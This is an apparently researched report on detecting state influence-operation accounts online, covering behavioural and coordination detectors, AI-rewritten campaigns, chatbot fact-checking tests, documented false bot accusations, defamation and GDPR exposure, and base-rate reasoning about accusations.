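Newer methods look for patterns in what an account does, whether or not software runs it. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 99 Reddit accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, together with 11,965 ordinary users, all active between 2015 and 2018. They described each account by how it reacts to situations. At any moment a user is in one of 12 states, such as having just received a reply that disagrees. The user then takes one of six actions:

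- wait for a reply
- start a new thread
- comment directly on the post that opened a thread
- reply to a comment and agree
- reply to a comment neutrally
- reply to a comment and disagree

A table of 72 numbers records how often an account takes each action in each state. For example, if an account received ten hostile replies and answered two of them with disagreement, the corresponding entry is 0.2. A random forest learns to identify trolls from these tables.

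The method uses what people wrote in only one step, where a language model classifies each reply as agreeing or disagreeing.

The researchers paired every troll with an ordinary user who had a similar number of recorded actions, and repeated this 25 times with different ordinary users. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying trolls and for identifying ordinary users. The best version scored 94.9%. It used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains one model to imitate an account until another model can't reliably distinguish the imitation from the original. Simple counting scored 93.9%, one point lower. A classifier that read the text of the same accounts scored 91.2%.

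The difference was much larger with only three actions per account, when simple counting scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. Trolls often began by creating several threads in quick succession, whereas new users usually started by replying. Over longer periods, 50 of the 99 trolls did little but create threads, and another 31 mostly posted top-level comments. Trolls were also about twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute (25.2% against 12.8%).

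Some of these patterns have more than one explanation. Troll activity peaked between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which Schneider and colleagues interpret as an effort to shape the day's discussion while Americans were getting up. It was also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, so the peak may just reflect the trolls' working hours.

With ten actions per account, the imitation method wrongly flagged 211 of 2,475 ordinary users (8.5%) and missed 11.2% of the trolls. The text classifier wrongly flagged 427 ordinary users (17.3%). Half the accounts in this test were trolls. On a real platform, where hardly any accounts are trolls, even an 8.5% error rate would mean that most flagged accounts were genuine.

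The test was also easier than real detection because the classifier was trained on some Internet Research Agency accounts and then tested on finding others from the same agency, site and years. The result shows that people doing the same job for the same employer behave alike, but not that the method would recognise a Chinese operation on X in 2026.

A detector that works well in one setting can do badly in another. "Digital DNA", an older method, writes an account's actions as a string of letters and looks for long sequences that several accounts share. It had separated spam bots from people on Twitter almost perfectly, but when Schneider and colleagues applied it to the Reddit trolls, with ten actions per account, it caught only 36.8% of them. With the same number of actions, a different method that also records the pauses between them did as well as the imitation method, with an F1 of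 about 90%.

The imitation method consistently failed to flag three of the 99 trolls. These accounts mostly replied to other people, as ordinary users do, and a reading of their posts found no clear sign of state influence. Reddit may have identified them as trolls by mistake, or it may have had login data that outsiders can't see. They could also have been private accounts that the agency's employees used off duty. An assistant could reasonably have called these accounts genuine based on the public evidence, but it might have been wrong.

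The researchers also simulated account hijacking, which may have happened to the Philippine culture blog in the Spamouflage case. They generated accounts that behaved like an ordinary user up to some point and like a troll afterwards. The behavioural method scored 90.1% when only the first 10% of the activity was ordinary, but 86.1% when the first half was, no better than the text classifier.

### Links between accounts

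Software that looks for coordination counts how often two accounts share the same link, post the same text or act at the same moment, and records a connection between them if they do so unusually often. It then flags groups with many strong connections as suspicious. This automates what Alethea did with the Doppelgänger network.

Some of the highest scores in the field come from comparisons of this kind. TrollMagnifier, which searches for accounts that behave like known trolls, reached an F1 of 97.8% on Russian trolls from the same Reddit disclosure, according to Schneider and colleagues' summary of earlier work. But its developers chose the ordinary accounts differently and left out any that Reddit had suspended, so the score doesn't show that TrollMagnifier would outperform the behavioural method on the same accounts. It also needs some confirmed trolls to start from, which a user with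 a single screenshot doesn't have.

Similarity can mislead too. Two news channels covering the same war will post many of the same stories, and volunteers in a campaign will share the same leaflet. Detectors therefore correct for how much each account posts. One common formula divides the number of matching posts, *c*, by the square root of the two accounts' total posts multiplied together:

strength of the link = *c* ÷ √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

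Two small accounts with 100 posts each and 20 matches score 0.2, while two busy news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches score only 0.05. The formula helps with large news outlets, but it can't distinguish a small group of paid operators from a small group of friends.

### What happens when AI rewrites every post

Operators can now avoid repeating themselves with almost no effort by having a language model write a hundred versions of one message. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes coordinated accounts adapting in similar ways, by changing their posting intervals and imitating the language of genuine communities.

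Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much this matters. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. Then they added fake channels to a copy of the data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign. Each fake channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus posts that pushed an invented story, such as a fictitious relief group diverting aid. A language model wrote all the fake channels' posts, and none of them went onto Telegram.

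They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen campaign channel higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gets 0.5.

| What the detector matches | AUC when the campaign is careless | AUC when the operator adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 when channels copy and paste | 0.36–0.53 when AI rewrites each post |
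| The same link within an hour | 1.00 when posts share a link | About chance without links |
| Posting in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 when channels post within five minutes of one another | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Similar wording within six hours | 0.86–0.93 after rewriting, if the story contains distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 if the story is vague |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vague post a day |

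The first three detectors became useless once the operator took one simple precaution. Matching by meaning was affected much less. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents what the post is about, so a paraphrase gets numbers close to the original's. It even matched Russian posts with English ones.

The scores of 0.87–0.94 in the last row are close to useless in practice, although they look respectable. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find at most one campaign channel. The rest would be genuine channels that happen to resemble each other.

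Those errors affected some groups of channels more than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, where each channel made one vague post a day in its own voice. At that setting, it wrongly flagged 16.6% of genuine channels. The rate was 30% for "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% for those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% for those aligned with Iran, but only 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels and zero for Israeli ones. The detector that matched wording had a different bias, and during the June 2025 war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels, though eight is too few to give a reliable percentage. A plausible explanation is that channels relaying the same sources look coordinated, and people with similar politics often read the same sources.

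The researchers also ran the experiment in a simulation where a language model played the genuine channels too. Every detector failed, including the one that matched meaning (AUC 0.57–0.61). The simulated genuine channels were already about 40 times more similar to each other than the real ones were, so a campaign couldn't stand out. This is mainly a warning to anyone who plans to test detectors on simulated data, but detectors might also fail this way if ordinary people let AI write most of their posts.

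In the simulation, some genuine channels came across the campaign's stories and repeated them, and detectors then flagged several of those channels as part of the campaign.

These campaigns were simulated, and real operators might be better or worse at hiding. The fake channels had only two weeks of history, and a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote all their text. The model's style let a simple classifier distinguish their posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. But an assistant shouldn't treat AI-sounding prose as a sign of an operation, because many genuine people use a chatbot to edit their posts.

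Rewriting text doesn't change technical evidence, such as the registration times of Doppelgänger's fake news domains, so attributions will have to rely more on that evidence as text becomes less informative.

### Tests of chatbots that people use

Most tests of chatbots on propaganda measure how well they judge whether a claim is true. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR ran one of the most relevant with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, and reported it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and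 Claude, each with web access.

On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. Its answer attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, when it actually came from a video impersonating the magazine, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

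Three-quarters is a good result for fact-checking, and NPR found that the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results did. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier audit in January, in which 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. But every story in the NPR test was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore didn't measure how often chatbots reject true stories, which would be the equivalent of wrongly accusing a genuine account. It also doesn't show whether a person who repeats one of these stories works for anyone.

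*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's and Perplexity's ratings of 100 posts that X users had asked Grok about with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite different figures from the same research, based on 188 posts, in which the Grok-3 model agreed with the fact-checkers nearly as often (57.9%) as they agreed with each other (59.3%). Agreement with fact-checkers isn't the same as accuracy, because they often disagree and can't all be right when they do.

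Results depend on which version of a product is tested. Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often when the researchers queried it through its API, the interface for software developers, than when it replied on X. After Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published errors it had found, OpenAI objected that testing through the API did not reflect the usual ChatGPT experience, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. Both objections are reasonable, and they apply equally to favorable results.

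Renault and colleagues measured judgments about posts, not about the people behind them. The two overlapped little in the requests Wack and Warren collected. Of those answered, 89.8% were about whether something was factually true, and most of the rest were about quotations or the authenticity of pictures. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Missing sources are a nuisance in a fact-check but would be much worse in an accusation, because the accused would have nothing to rebut.

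The closest thing to a test of attribution is DFRLab's June 2025 investigation, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. During the war's first days, X users asked Grok whether certain accounts with official-sounding names belonged to the Iranian state. Grok told one user that an account called Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military and told another that it was not. Its profile contained the label "Commentary account". Grok also linked a second account to Iran's government in one answer but not in another.

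This should have been an easy case, because a government has every reason to make its real accounts recognisable. But two accounts are too few to calculate an error rate.

DFRLab found more evidence of inconsistency in Grok's 312 replies to users asking about one fake video, which supposedly showed a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv. Before other users attached a correction to the post, 31% of the replies confirmed the damage, and the answer sometimes changed within the same minute. If Grok were equally erratic about accounts, someone who wanted to call an opponent a bot could keep asking until it agreed. Grok has changed since mid-2025, so a developer would have to repeat the test to find out whether it still behaves this way.

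A brief search found no test from 2026 in which current frontier models judge whether accounts belong to an influence operation or name who is behind them. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), the closest by name, measures whether models will help write propaganda. It draws on more than 2,100 real information operations and covers 17 models from eight providers. Most of the models helped at least some of the time, but these results don't show how well they can recognise accounts that belong to an operation.

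Today's models could plausibly do well with the right material. Schneider and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models helped detect operation accounts after researchers had written out the accounts' metadata and network connections as text. A user who supplies a thousand timestamped posts gives an assistant similar material. No current assistant has a published error rate for the much more common case, in which a user supplies one post and asks, "Is this a Russian bot?"

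## Documented false accusations and the harm they did

Governments, researchers and newspapers have wrongly called real people bots or Russian agents, often with far more evidence than a single pasted post provides. In most of these cases, someone had evidence about one of the five questions that "is this a Russian bot?" combines and used it to answer a different one.

### Two accounts in a British briefing

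In April 2018 British newspapers reported a 4,000% increase in Russian bot activity on Twitter after the Salisbury poisoning and a chemical attack in Syria. They singled out two accounts, Ian56789 and Partisangirl, and some papers called them "propaganda bots". The people behind both accounts then appeared on camera, and one of them denied being a robot.

Channel 4's fact-checkers traced the story to a briefing for selected journalists, where officials had named the two accounts. Government experts had been monitoring a broad range of Twitter accounts, including many that weren't automated. Officials conceded to Channel 4 that neither account was a bot, but insisted they had never said they were, and had only called them suspicious and part of a wider disinformation campaign.

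Both accounts had posted conspiracy theories, including a claim that 9/11 was an "inside job". Those posts are relevant to whether the accounts' claims were true, but they aren't evidence of automation. Channel 4 concluded that the implication of bots "controlled directly by the Kremlin" appeared to be false. The videos disprove only the automation, since a person on camera can still work for a government, but Channel 4 reported no evidence that either of these two did.

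The officials' fallback position was also harder to refute than the headlines. Someone accused of being a bot can disprove it with a one-minute video, but it's not clear what they could film to show that they aren't part of a "broader disinformation campaign".

### Ordinary people on a list of Russian accounts

In November 2017 the US House Intelligence Committee published a list of accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm. Two researchers at Clemson University worked with journalists to find and speak to four people whose accounts were on the list. None had any connection with the agency, according to *Troll Factories* (Linvill and Warren, 2018). By July 2018, when WIRED reported on how Americans had ended up on the list, the committee had issued an updated version that left out the four and several others.

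The updated list still contained probable mistakes. Linvill and Warren collected the tweets of its 3,841 accounts and set aside 24 accounts that seemed to have no part in the agency's campaigns. Six advertised things like payday loans and essay-writing services, and 18 behaved like ordinary people. Those 18 make up roughly 0.6% of the about 2,800 listed accounts that tweeted during the study period.

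That error rate is much lower than those of the detectors in the previous section, as expected from a company that could see its users' logins. The true rate could be higher, because a genuine user who argued about politics all day would have looked much like a troll and stayed on the list. It could also be lower, since some of the 18 may have belonged to the agency's staff or been accounts it had acquired but not yet used.

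The 24 accounts had posted 154,832 tweets, compared with the 1,875,029 that Linvill and Warren kept for analysis. Researchers who trained a detector on the unfiltered list would have given it ordinary people's posts as examples of Russian trolling.

### Hamilton 68

In August 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that studies foreign interference, launched a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among 600 Twitter accounts "linked to Russian influence efforts". Journalists used it to report that Russian accounts were promoting various American causes.

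*The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the Alliance's own description, explains how its analysts chose the 600. They started from three groups:

- users who openly supported Russia
- users who had spread disinformation in step with the state outlets RT and Sputnik
- accounts that appeared to use automation to boost others

They then scored thousands of accounts on how much they interacted with each group and how closely they resembled its original members, and monitored the most relevant ones. The scores measured closeness to a network, so they couldn't distinguish a Russian operator from an American who reads RT every morning and shares what they like. The Alliance wrote at the time that some users on the list fitted the second description.

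The Alliance also called the list "at least 98 percent accurate", which left up to 12 accounts that might not be relevant. By "accurate" it meant relevant to Russian influence, and the sincere American would count as relevant. Anyone who thought the figure meant 98% of the accounts were Russian would have badly misunderstood it.

In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the Hamilton 68 dashboard. Yoel Roth, a senior trust and safety official, had written that it "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots". Soave (2023) reports in *Twitter Files*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, that colleagues advised against criticising the Alliance in public. Taibbi calls the project "one of the great media frauds of all time" in *Responding to Hamilton 68*, published by Racket News.

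The Alliance replied in its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard 2017 2018* that it had always described the accounts as a mix of bots, trolls and real users. It had never published the names, partly to protect people on the list from harassment. It had also objected when news outlets said conservative hashtags had Russian origins, including one supporting the Fox News host Laura Ingraham. Twitter's data later showed that accounts tied to foreign operations had mentioned #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about the FBI, more than 5,000 times. The Alliance's analysts had said at the time that Russian-linked accounts were probably a "very, very small percentage" of the total.

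The Alliance has the stronger case on the written record. Soave describes the 600 accounts as "alleged to be Russian bots", which the methodology plainly does not allege. But readers could easily get that impression from a dashboard with a Russian theme and a live list of hashtags, and the caveats were on a separate page. The Alliance's two documents are also hard to reconcile. The methodology says that analysts "manually reviewed the final list", while the fact sheet says that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts". The review may have been a quick search for noise, but few readers in 2017 would have guessed that.

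Keeping the list secret protected the people on it, but it also kept them from objecting and outsiders from checking the 98% figure. The harm therefore fell more on causes than on named people. Supporters of a hashtag saw news reports that Russians were behind it. The Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018 and moved to tracking openly state-run accounts.

### A country on every profile

In November 2025, X added country labels to accounts, giving everyone a piece of evidence that only the platform used to have. Some of the resulting suspicions were justified. A popular account that poses as an American patriot but operates from another continent has misled its followers about something they care about.

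Many people went further and inferred that a foreign government was responsible, but money is at least as good an explanation. X shares advertising revenue with users, and bot farms can profit from this, as Elmas (2026) notes in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*. Someone abroad may post about Donald Trump simply because Americans click on posts about him.

The labels also gave wrong locations. Motasem Dalloul, a Palestinian journalist in Gaza, was labeled as being in Poland, and he posted a video from Gaza to answer people who called him a fraud. A VPN or a foreign mobile connection would explain such a label. X soon withdrew some of the information, but users had already saved it in screenshots.

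### The week the Russian bots supposedly fell silent

In October 2026, within a day of the third strike on Yandex's data centres, X users claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian bots. The claim cast suspicion on whole political movements, including supporters of the AfD, Donald Trump and Reform UK, and on critics of the American scientist Anthony Fauci. Graphika counted 6.3 million views for six of the most widely shared posts.

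Prominent people repeated the claim. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the strikes had reduced the number of bots promoting pro-Kremlin hate, as Allnutt reported on 12 October in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*. Well-known liberal commentators also repeated it, according to DiResta (2026) in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*. Ordinary users said social media suddenly felt more pleasant, with fewer hostile replies.

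The most cited evidence was an authentic chart from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. By 11 October, automated visits from Yandex's network had dropped to 0.4% of their recent high.

Most of the confusion came from the word "bot". The chart counted visits by what Cloudflare calls "verified bots", which are automated visitors whose operators are known, such as search engine crawlers. In *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, Holnburger (2026), of the German research centre CeMAS, contrasts these with social bots, which imitate people on platforms such as X. Cloudflare can hardly measure social bots, because they are built to look human and because it sees only the sites that use its services. Holnburger blames both the vocabulary and wishful thinking for the confusion.

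The other evidence was no better.

| Claim | Evidence offered | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Russian accounts went silent | Cloudflare's chart | Automated web traffic from Yandex, mostly its search crawler |
| Reform UK's traffic collapsed | The same chart with the party's logo beside it (674,000 views) | Nothing about Reform UK |
| Activity around the AfD fell by 30%, then 56% | A chart posted by Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament | Unclear, since the chart names no platform or source |
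| Social media became friendlier | Users' impressions | Nothing |

Zdechovský had written that the figures were telling if confirmed. The next day *Le Parisien* repeated the claim without that caveat, under a headline saying that pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity had collapsed.

Graphika tested the claims against its own data on political communities and public counts from Reddit. In the AfD-related communities, the 4% fall in Sunday posts was well within the usual variation, and the number of accounts posting fell only from 1,037 a week earlier to 1,022. If Russian operators had been running a large part of that community from Yandex's servers, far more than 15 accounts should have disappeared. None of the communities named in the posts lost their active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces, as one would expect from an outage at a Russian company.

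LetsData, a Ukrainian company that monitors disinformation, instead examined networks it had already linked to Russia. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* that these networks had kept to their usual weekly pattern. One network that had previously spread fake copies of the German newspaper *Die Welt* was now promoting a fake site of Ukrinform, the Ukrainian news agency. The finding is more persuasive because a Ukrainian monitor had little reason to play down the success of Ukrainian drones.

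The data show that the strikes produced no visible silence, so nobody could have used silence to tell which accounts were Russian. Neither result rules out Russian accounts in these political communities, since an operation might have used servers unconnected to Yandex and carried on as before.

Anyone outside the platforms would have found it difficult to check the claim within hours. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some platform data, but Holnburger writes that the procedures are slow and that platforms often refuse applications. But anyone could find an account that had stopped posting and call it a silenced bot, and people rarely post screenshots of accounts that are still posting as normal.

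There seems to be no public record of what chatbots told users who asked about the claim that week. An assistant with web search would have found a president, a member of the European Parliament and a national newspaper supporting it. Allnutt had reported researchers' doubts by 12 October, but the analyses from Graphika and CeMAS did not come out until 13 and 14 October. Before then, the best way to avoid repeating the false claim was to work out what Cloudflare's chart counted, which was possible on the first day.

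### Who gets called a bot, and by whom

In October 2026 people were ready to believe that their political opponents were Russian software. Research on everyday accusations suggests that this is common.

Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected 22.3 million English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". They trained a language model on 2,000 hand-labelled examples to find the replies that accused someone of being a bot, and it identified just over 9 million. On a test sample, 94% of the replies the model flagged were accusations, and it found 92% of the accusations in the sample.

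The meaning of "bot" as an accusation changed around 2017. Up to 2016, the words people used in much the same way included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they were mostly insults, led by "troll", "idiot" and "moron". The accusers' own tweets also became more toxic, while a comparison set of ordinary replies stayed about the same. In the early years, people often accused accounts that sent repetitive greetings or canned customer-service replies. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of accused tweets concerned political debates, and most of the rest involved repetition, including people calling each other bots in a loop.

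The researchers also checked whether accounts with more accusers had higher scores from Botometer, the error-prone bot detector described in the previous section. Among 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots, the correlation was 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 afterwards, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always rise together. Botometer's own errors would weaken any relationship, and it doesn't detect trolls run by people. Even so, the later figure gives little reason to think that an account is a bot because many people have called it one.

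Private suspicion looks somewhat more sensible. Elmas filtered out bulk use of Botometer by researchers and scripts, then studied 1.18 million checks that members of the public ran between September 2020 and June 2023. People didn't just check new accounts with digits in their names. The typical account they checked was almost four years old, compared with two for Twitter users in general, and 9.6% of the accounts had a name ending in a long string of digits, hardly more than the 8.8% among accounts in general.

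Accounts that many people checked had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. But 85.3% of all checked accounts were checked only once in nearly three years. A user who asks an assistant about a stranger usually resembles that lone checker. Suspicion also rises when bots are in the news. The largest surge came in 2022, when Elon Musk and Twitter were arguing publicly about how many bots the platform had.

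#### Do people suspect their opponents?

In the United States, people's political leanings probably affect whom they mistake for a bot, although the experimental results differ in the details. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 656 people to distinguish bots with partisan personas from human users. Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people. *Not our kind of crowd!* reports an experiment with 619 participants in which political leanings again explained systematic errors, and a survey of 452 Twitter users who tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political adversaries.

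Assenmacher and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues found this bias only in more experienced Twitter users, not among participants as a whole. One explanation is that experienced users know "bot" as an insult and use it for people they dislike, without believing that software is involved.

Real accusations show a partisan pattern too. Among 2,670 pairs of American users, most accusers leaned left and most of the accused leaned right. This doesn't prove that the left is more careless, because the Internet Research Agency also ran more accounts posing as right-wing Americans (617) than as left-wing ones (230), by Linvill and Warren's count.

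### Why nobody knows how often attributions are wrong

No source gives an overall rate of false attribution. Calculating one would require knowing who really ran a representative sample of accused accounts, and that usually comes out only by accident. For a false accusation to be exposed, the accused person has to hear about it, care enough to respond and be able to prove who they are. The two people in the British case could go on television, but a user whose account is deleted in a mass removal may never learn that the platform mistook them for a Russian.

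It is also unclear what counts as an error. The newspapers were wrong to call Partisangirl a bot, but without published evidence, nobody can judge whether officials were right to call the account part of a campaign. The few figures that exist come from narrow settings, such as the 0.6% on the congressional list, and can't be used to estimate how often accusations by newspapers, strangers or chatbots are wrong. For chatbots, 0.6% would be a very optimistic guess because they have less data than Twitter had.

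### What an accusation costs

#### The person named

Public accusations can draw in many people. In Assenmacher and colleagues' data, the account most often called a bot received 1,321 direct accusations from 983 people. The accused may then have to give up their privacy to clear their name, as the people in the British case did. The Alliance for Securing Democracy kept its list secret partly because it feared that people would harass the listed users or publish their private details, even though it thought the list was at least 98% accurate.

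Some visitors to Botometer evidently disputed its classifications. The site let them label an account as a bot, a human or a mixture, and 3,528 of the 5,710 responses were "human". People who argued for "human" typically claimed that the account was their own.

The lasting harm from these accusations is largely unknown. Elmas found that accounts people had checked were more likely than comparable ones to stop posting later, but Twitter suspended some of them for good reason, so the figures don't show how many genuine users gave up. Assenmacher and colleagues list the effect on individuals as a topic for future research.

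#### Dissidents and people who write in other languages

Twitter users increasingly linked the accusation of being a bot to nationality. "Russian" became one of the words most closely associated with "bot" in 2018, followed by "foreigner" in 2020 and "Chinese" in 2021. Someone from one of those countries, or who writes English like someone who grew up there, can expect to be called a bot more often than others, whatever they think of that country's government.

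People who criticise a repressive government often use an invented name, hide their location or open a new account to protect themselves, and these precautions can look suspicious. An assistant that adds up such signs will tend to flag the people whom state-run operations attack. Evidence of this harm is mostly indirect. Dalloul's case shows it happening to one person, and the Telegram experiment in the previous section shows that a detector can wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Nobody appears to have measured how often people wrongly call dissidents foreign agents.

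#### Public debate

Calling someone a bot gives the accuser an excuse not to answer them. Assenmacher and colleagues describe the word as a way to dehumanise people, because it denies that the target is a person with a view. They cite Halperin's study of 525 comments on Israeli politicians' Facebook pages before the 2019 election, in which partisans used "bot" to belittle right-wing people who were plainly human.

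A verdict on one account may also change how people see the others. Elmas cites an experiment in which marking some content as AI-generated made unmarked content nearby seem more authentic. If the same holds for accounts, an assistant that wrongly accuses one user would make the rest of the thread look more trustworthy than it is.

#### Trust in elections

The evidence is thinnest for harm to public trust. The Yandex posts encouraged people to believe that much of the visible support for three political movements was fake. Someone who believes that has a reason to distrust the result when one of those movements wins. Real supporters who read that such support was fake have a reason to distrust whoever said so, including newspapers and fact-checkers who may be right the next time. Both effects are plausible, but none of the work on this episode measured them.

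Missing a real operation does harm too, and any sensible threshold for accusations has to weigh one against the other.

### Legal exposure

A company whose assistant calls someone a foreign agent could face a defamation claim, because the statement is a damaging claim of fact that is hard to defend if wrong. The best-known cases so far have involved other kinds of false statements.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The court found that the journalist had quickly realised the story was false, that ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and that Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. Much of that reasoning would be weaker for a chatbot's public reply on X, because other users read the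 reply without having asked for it, and some will want to believe it.

Other claimants have done better than Walters. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025. He sued Google that October. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a statement in an AI-generated search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the firm. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, a kind of concrete loss that Walters lacked.

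The closest precedent is probably a German court case. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim injunction against xAI, the company behind Grok, after Grok falsely wrote on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. An assistant that wrongly attributed an account to a government would be making a very similar claim, that the account secretly had state backing.

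Cautious wording reduces the risk of a defamation claim but doesn't remove it. English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate them, but all three can be defamatory. A claimant in England must show serious harm to their reputation, while a defendant who relies on truth must prove the statement was true. A company whose assistant says "This account is probably Russian" could therefore have to prove that probability with one post as its evidence.

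Article 5 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, even when an error harms nobody's reputation. Whoever is responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. A pseudonymous account counts as personal data if someone could reasonably work out who owns it. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb cited the accuracy rule in a complaint to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. Noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes doesn't make inaccurate data lawful.

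Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of data that reveal political opinions, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it also covers sensitive facts that can only be inferred. The exception for information that people have manifestly made public themselves probably covers a user who writes "I support the AfD" on an open profile. It is much harder to apply to an assistant's guess, from a few posts about Ukraine, that a user is secretly loyal to Moscow.

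## Base rates and the threshold for making an accusation

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Genuine accounts far outnumber those in influence operations, so a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than there are operation accounts.

The base rate is the share of accounts that belong to an operation, before weighing the evidence about any particular account. If 10 of 1,000 accounts belong to one, the base rate is 1%. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 9 of those 10. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 50 of the 990 genuine accounts, so only about 15% of the roughly 59 flagged accounts belong to the operation.

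The answer changes enormously with the base rate. The table uses 10,000 accounts to avoid fractions.

| Base rate | Operation accounts | Operation accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Suppose users asked Grok about 500 accounts a day, and 1% of them belonged to operations. This detector would catch four or five operation accounts a day and wrongly flag about 25 genuine ones, or roughly 9,000 a year.

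### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the same results without counting accounts. Write O for "the account belongs to an operation", G for "the account is genuine" and E for the evidence. P(E | O) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the account belongs to an operation. The rule for each possibility is:

P(O | E) = P(E | O) × P(O) ÷ P(E)

P(G | E) = P(E | G) × P(G) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate:

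P(O | E) ÷ P(G | E) = [P(O) ÷ P(G)] × [P(E | O) ÷ P(E | G)]

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the account belongs to an operation than if it does not. For a flag from this detector, it is 90% ÷ 5%, or 18. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18 ÷ (18 + 99), or 15%, as before.

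Evidence from the text of one post is usually much weaker than that. Suppose the post about military aid to Ukraine repeats a line that operation accounts use twice as often as genuine critics of the aid. The odds that the account belongs to an operation rise from 1:99 to 2:99. The probability therefore rises from 1% to about 2%, so the account is still almost certainly genuine.

Any score that claims to be a probability has a base rate built into it. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that Botometer's ordinary score assumed that about half of all accounts were bots. A second score assumed 15%, a figure that came from running an earlier version of Botometer without checking the results by hand. An ordinary score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. With a base rate of 15%, the same evidence gives 41%, and with a base rate of 1% it gives 4%. (This generously assumes that the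 original score was accurate for the accounts used to build it.)

A language model's answer of "80% likely to be a bot" depends on an implicit base rate as well as the evidence, and that base rate may well be too high. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that people who label accounts by hand expect far too many bots, because of press coverage and a narrow idea of how normal people behave online. A model trained on the same coverage could have the same bias.

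### Which base rate to use

Few platforms publish both their number of users and the number of accounts they remove for suspected involvement in influence operations, but Bluesky (2026) does. In 2025 it removed 3,619 such accounts and ended the year with 41.41 million users, or about one removal for every 11,400 users (0.009%). These accounts made up 0.17% of the 2.08 million that Bluesky took down for all reasons.

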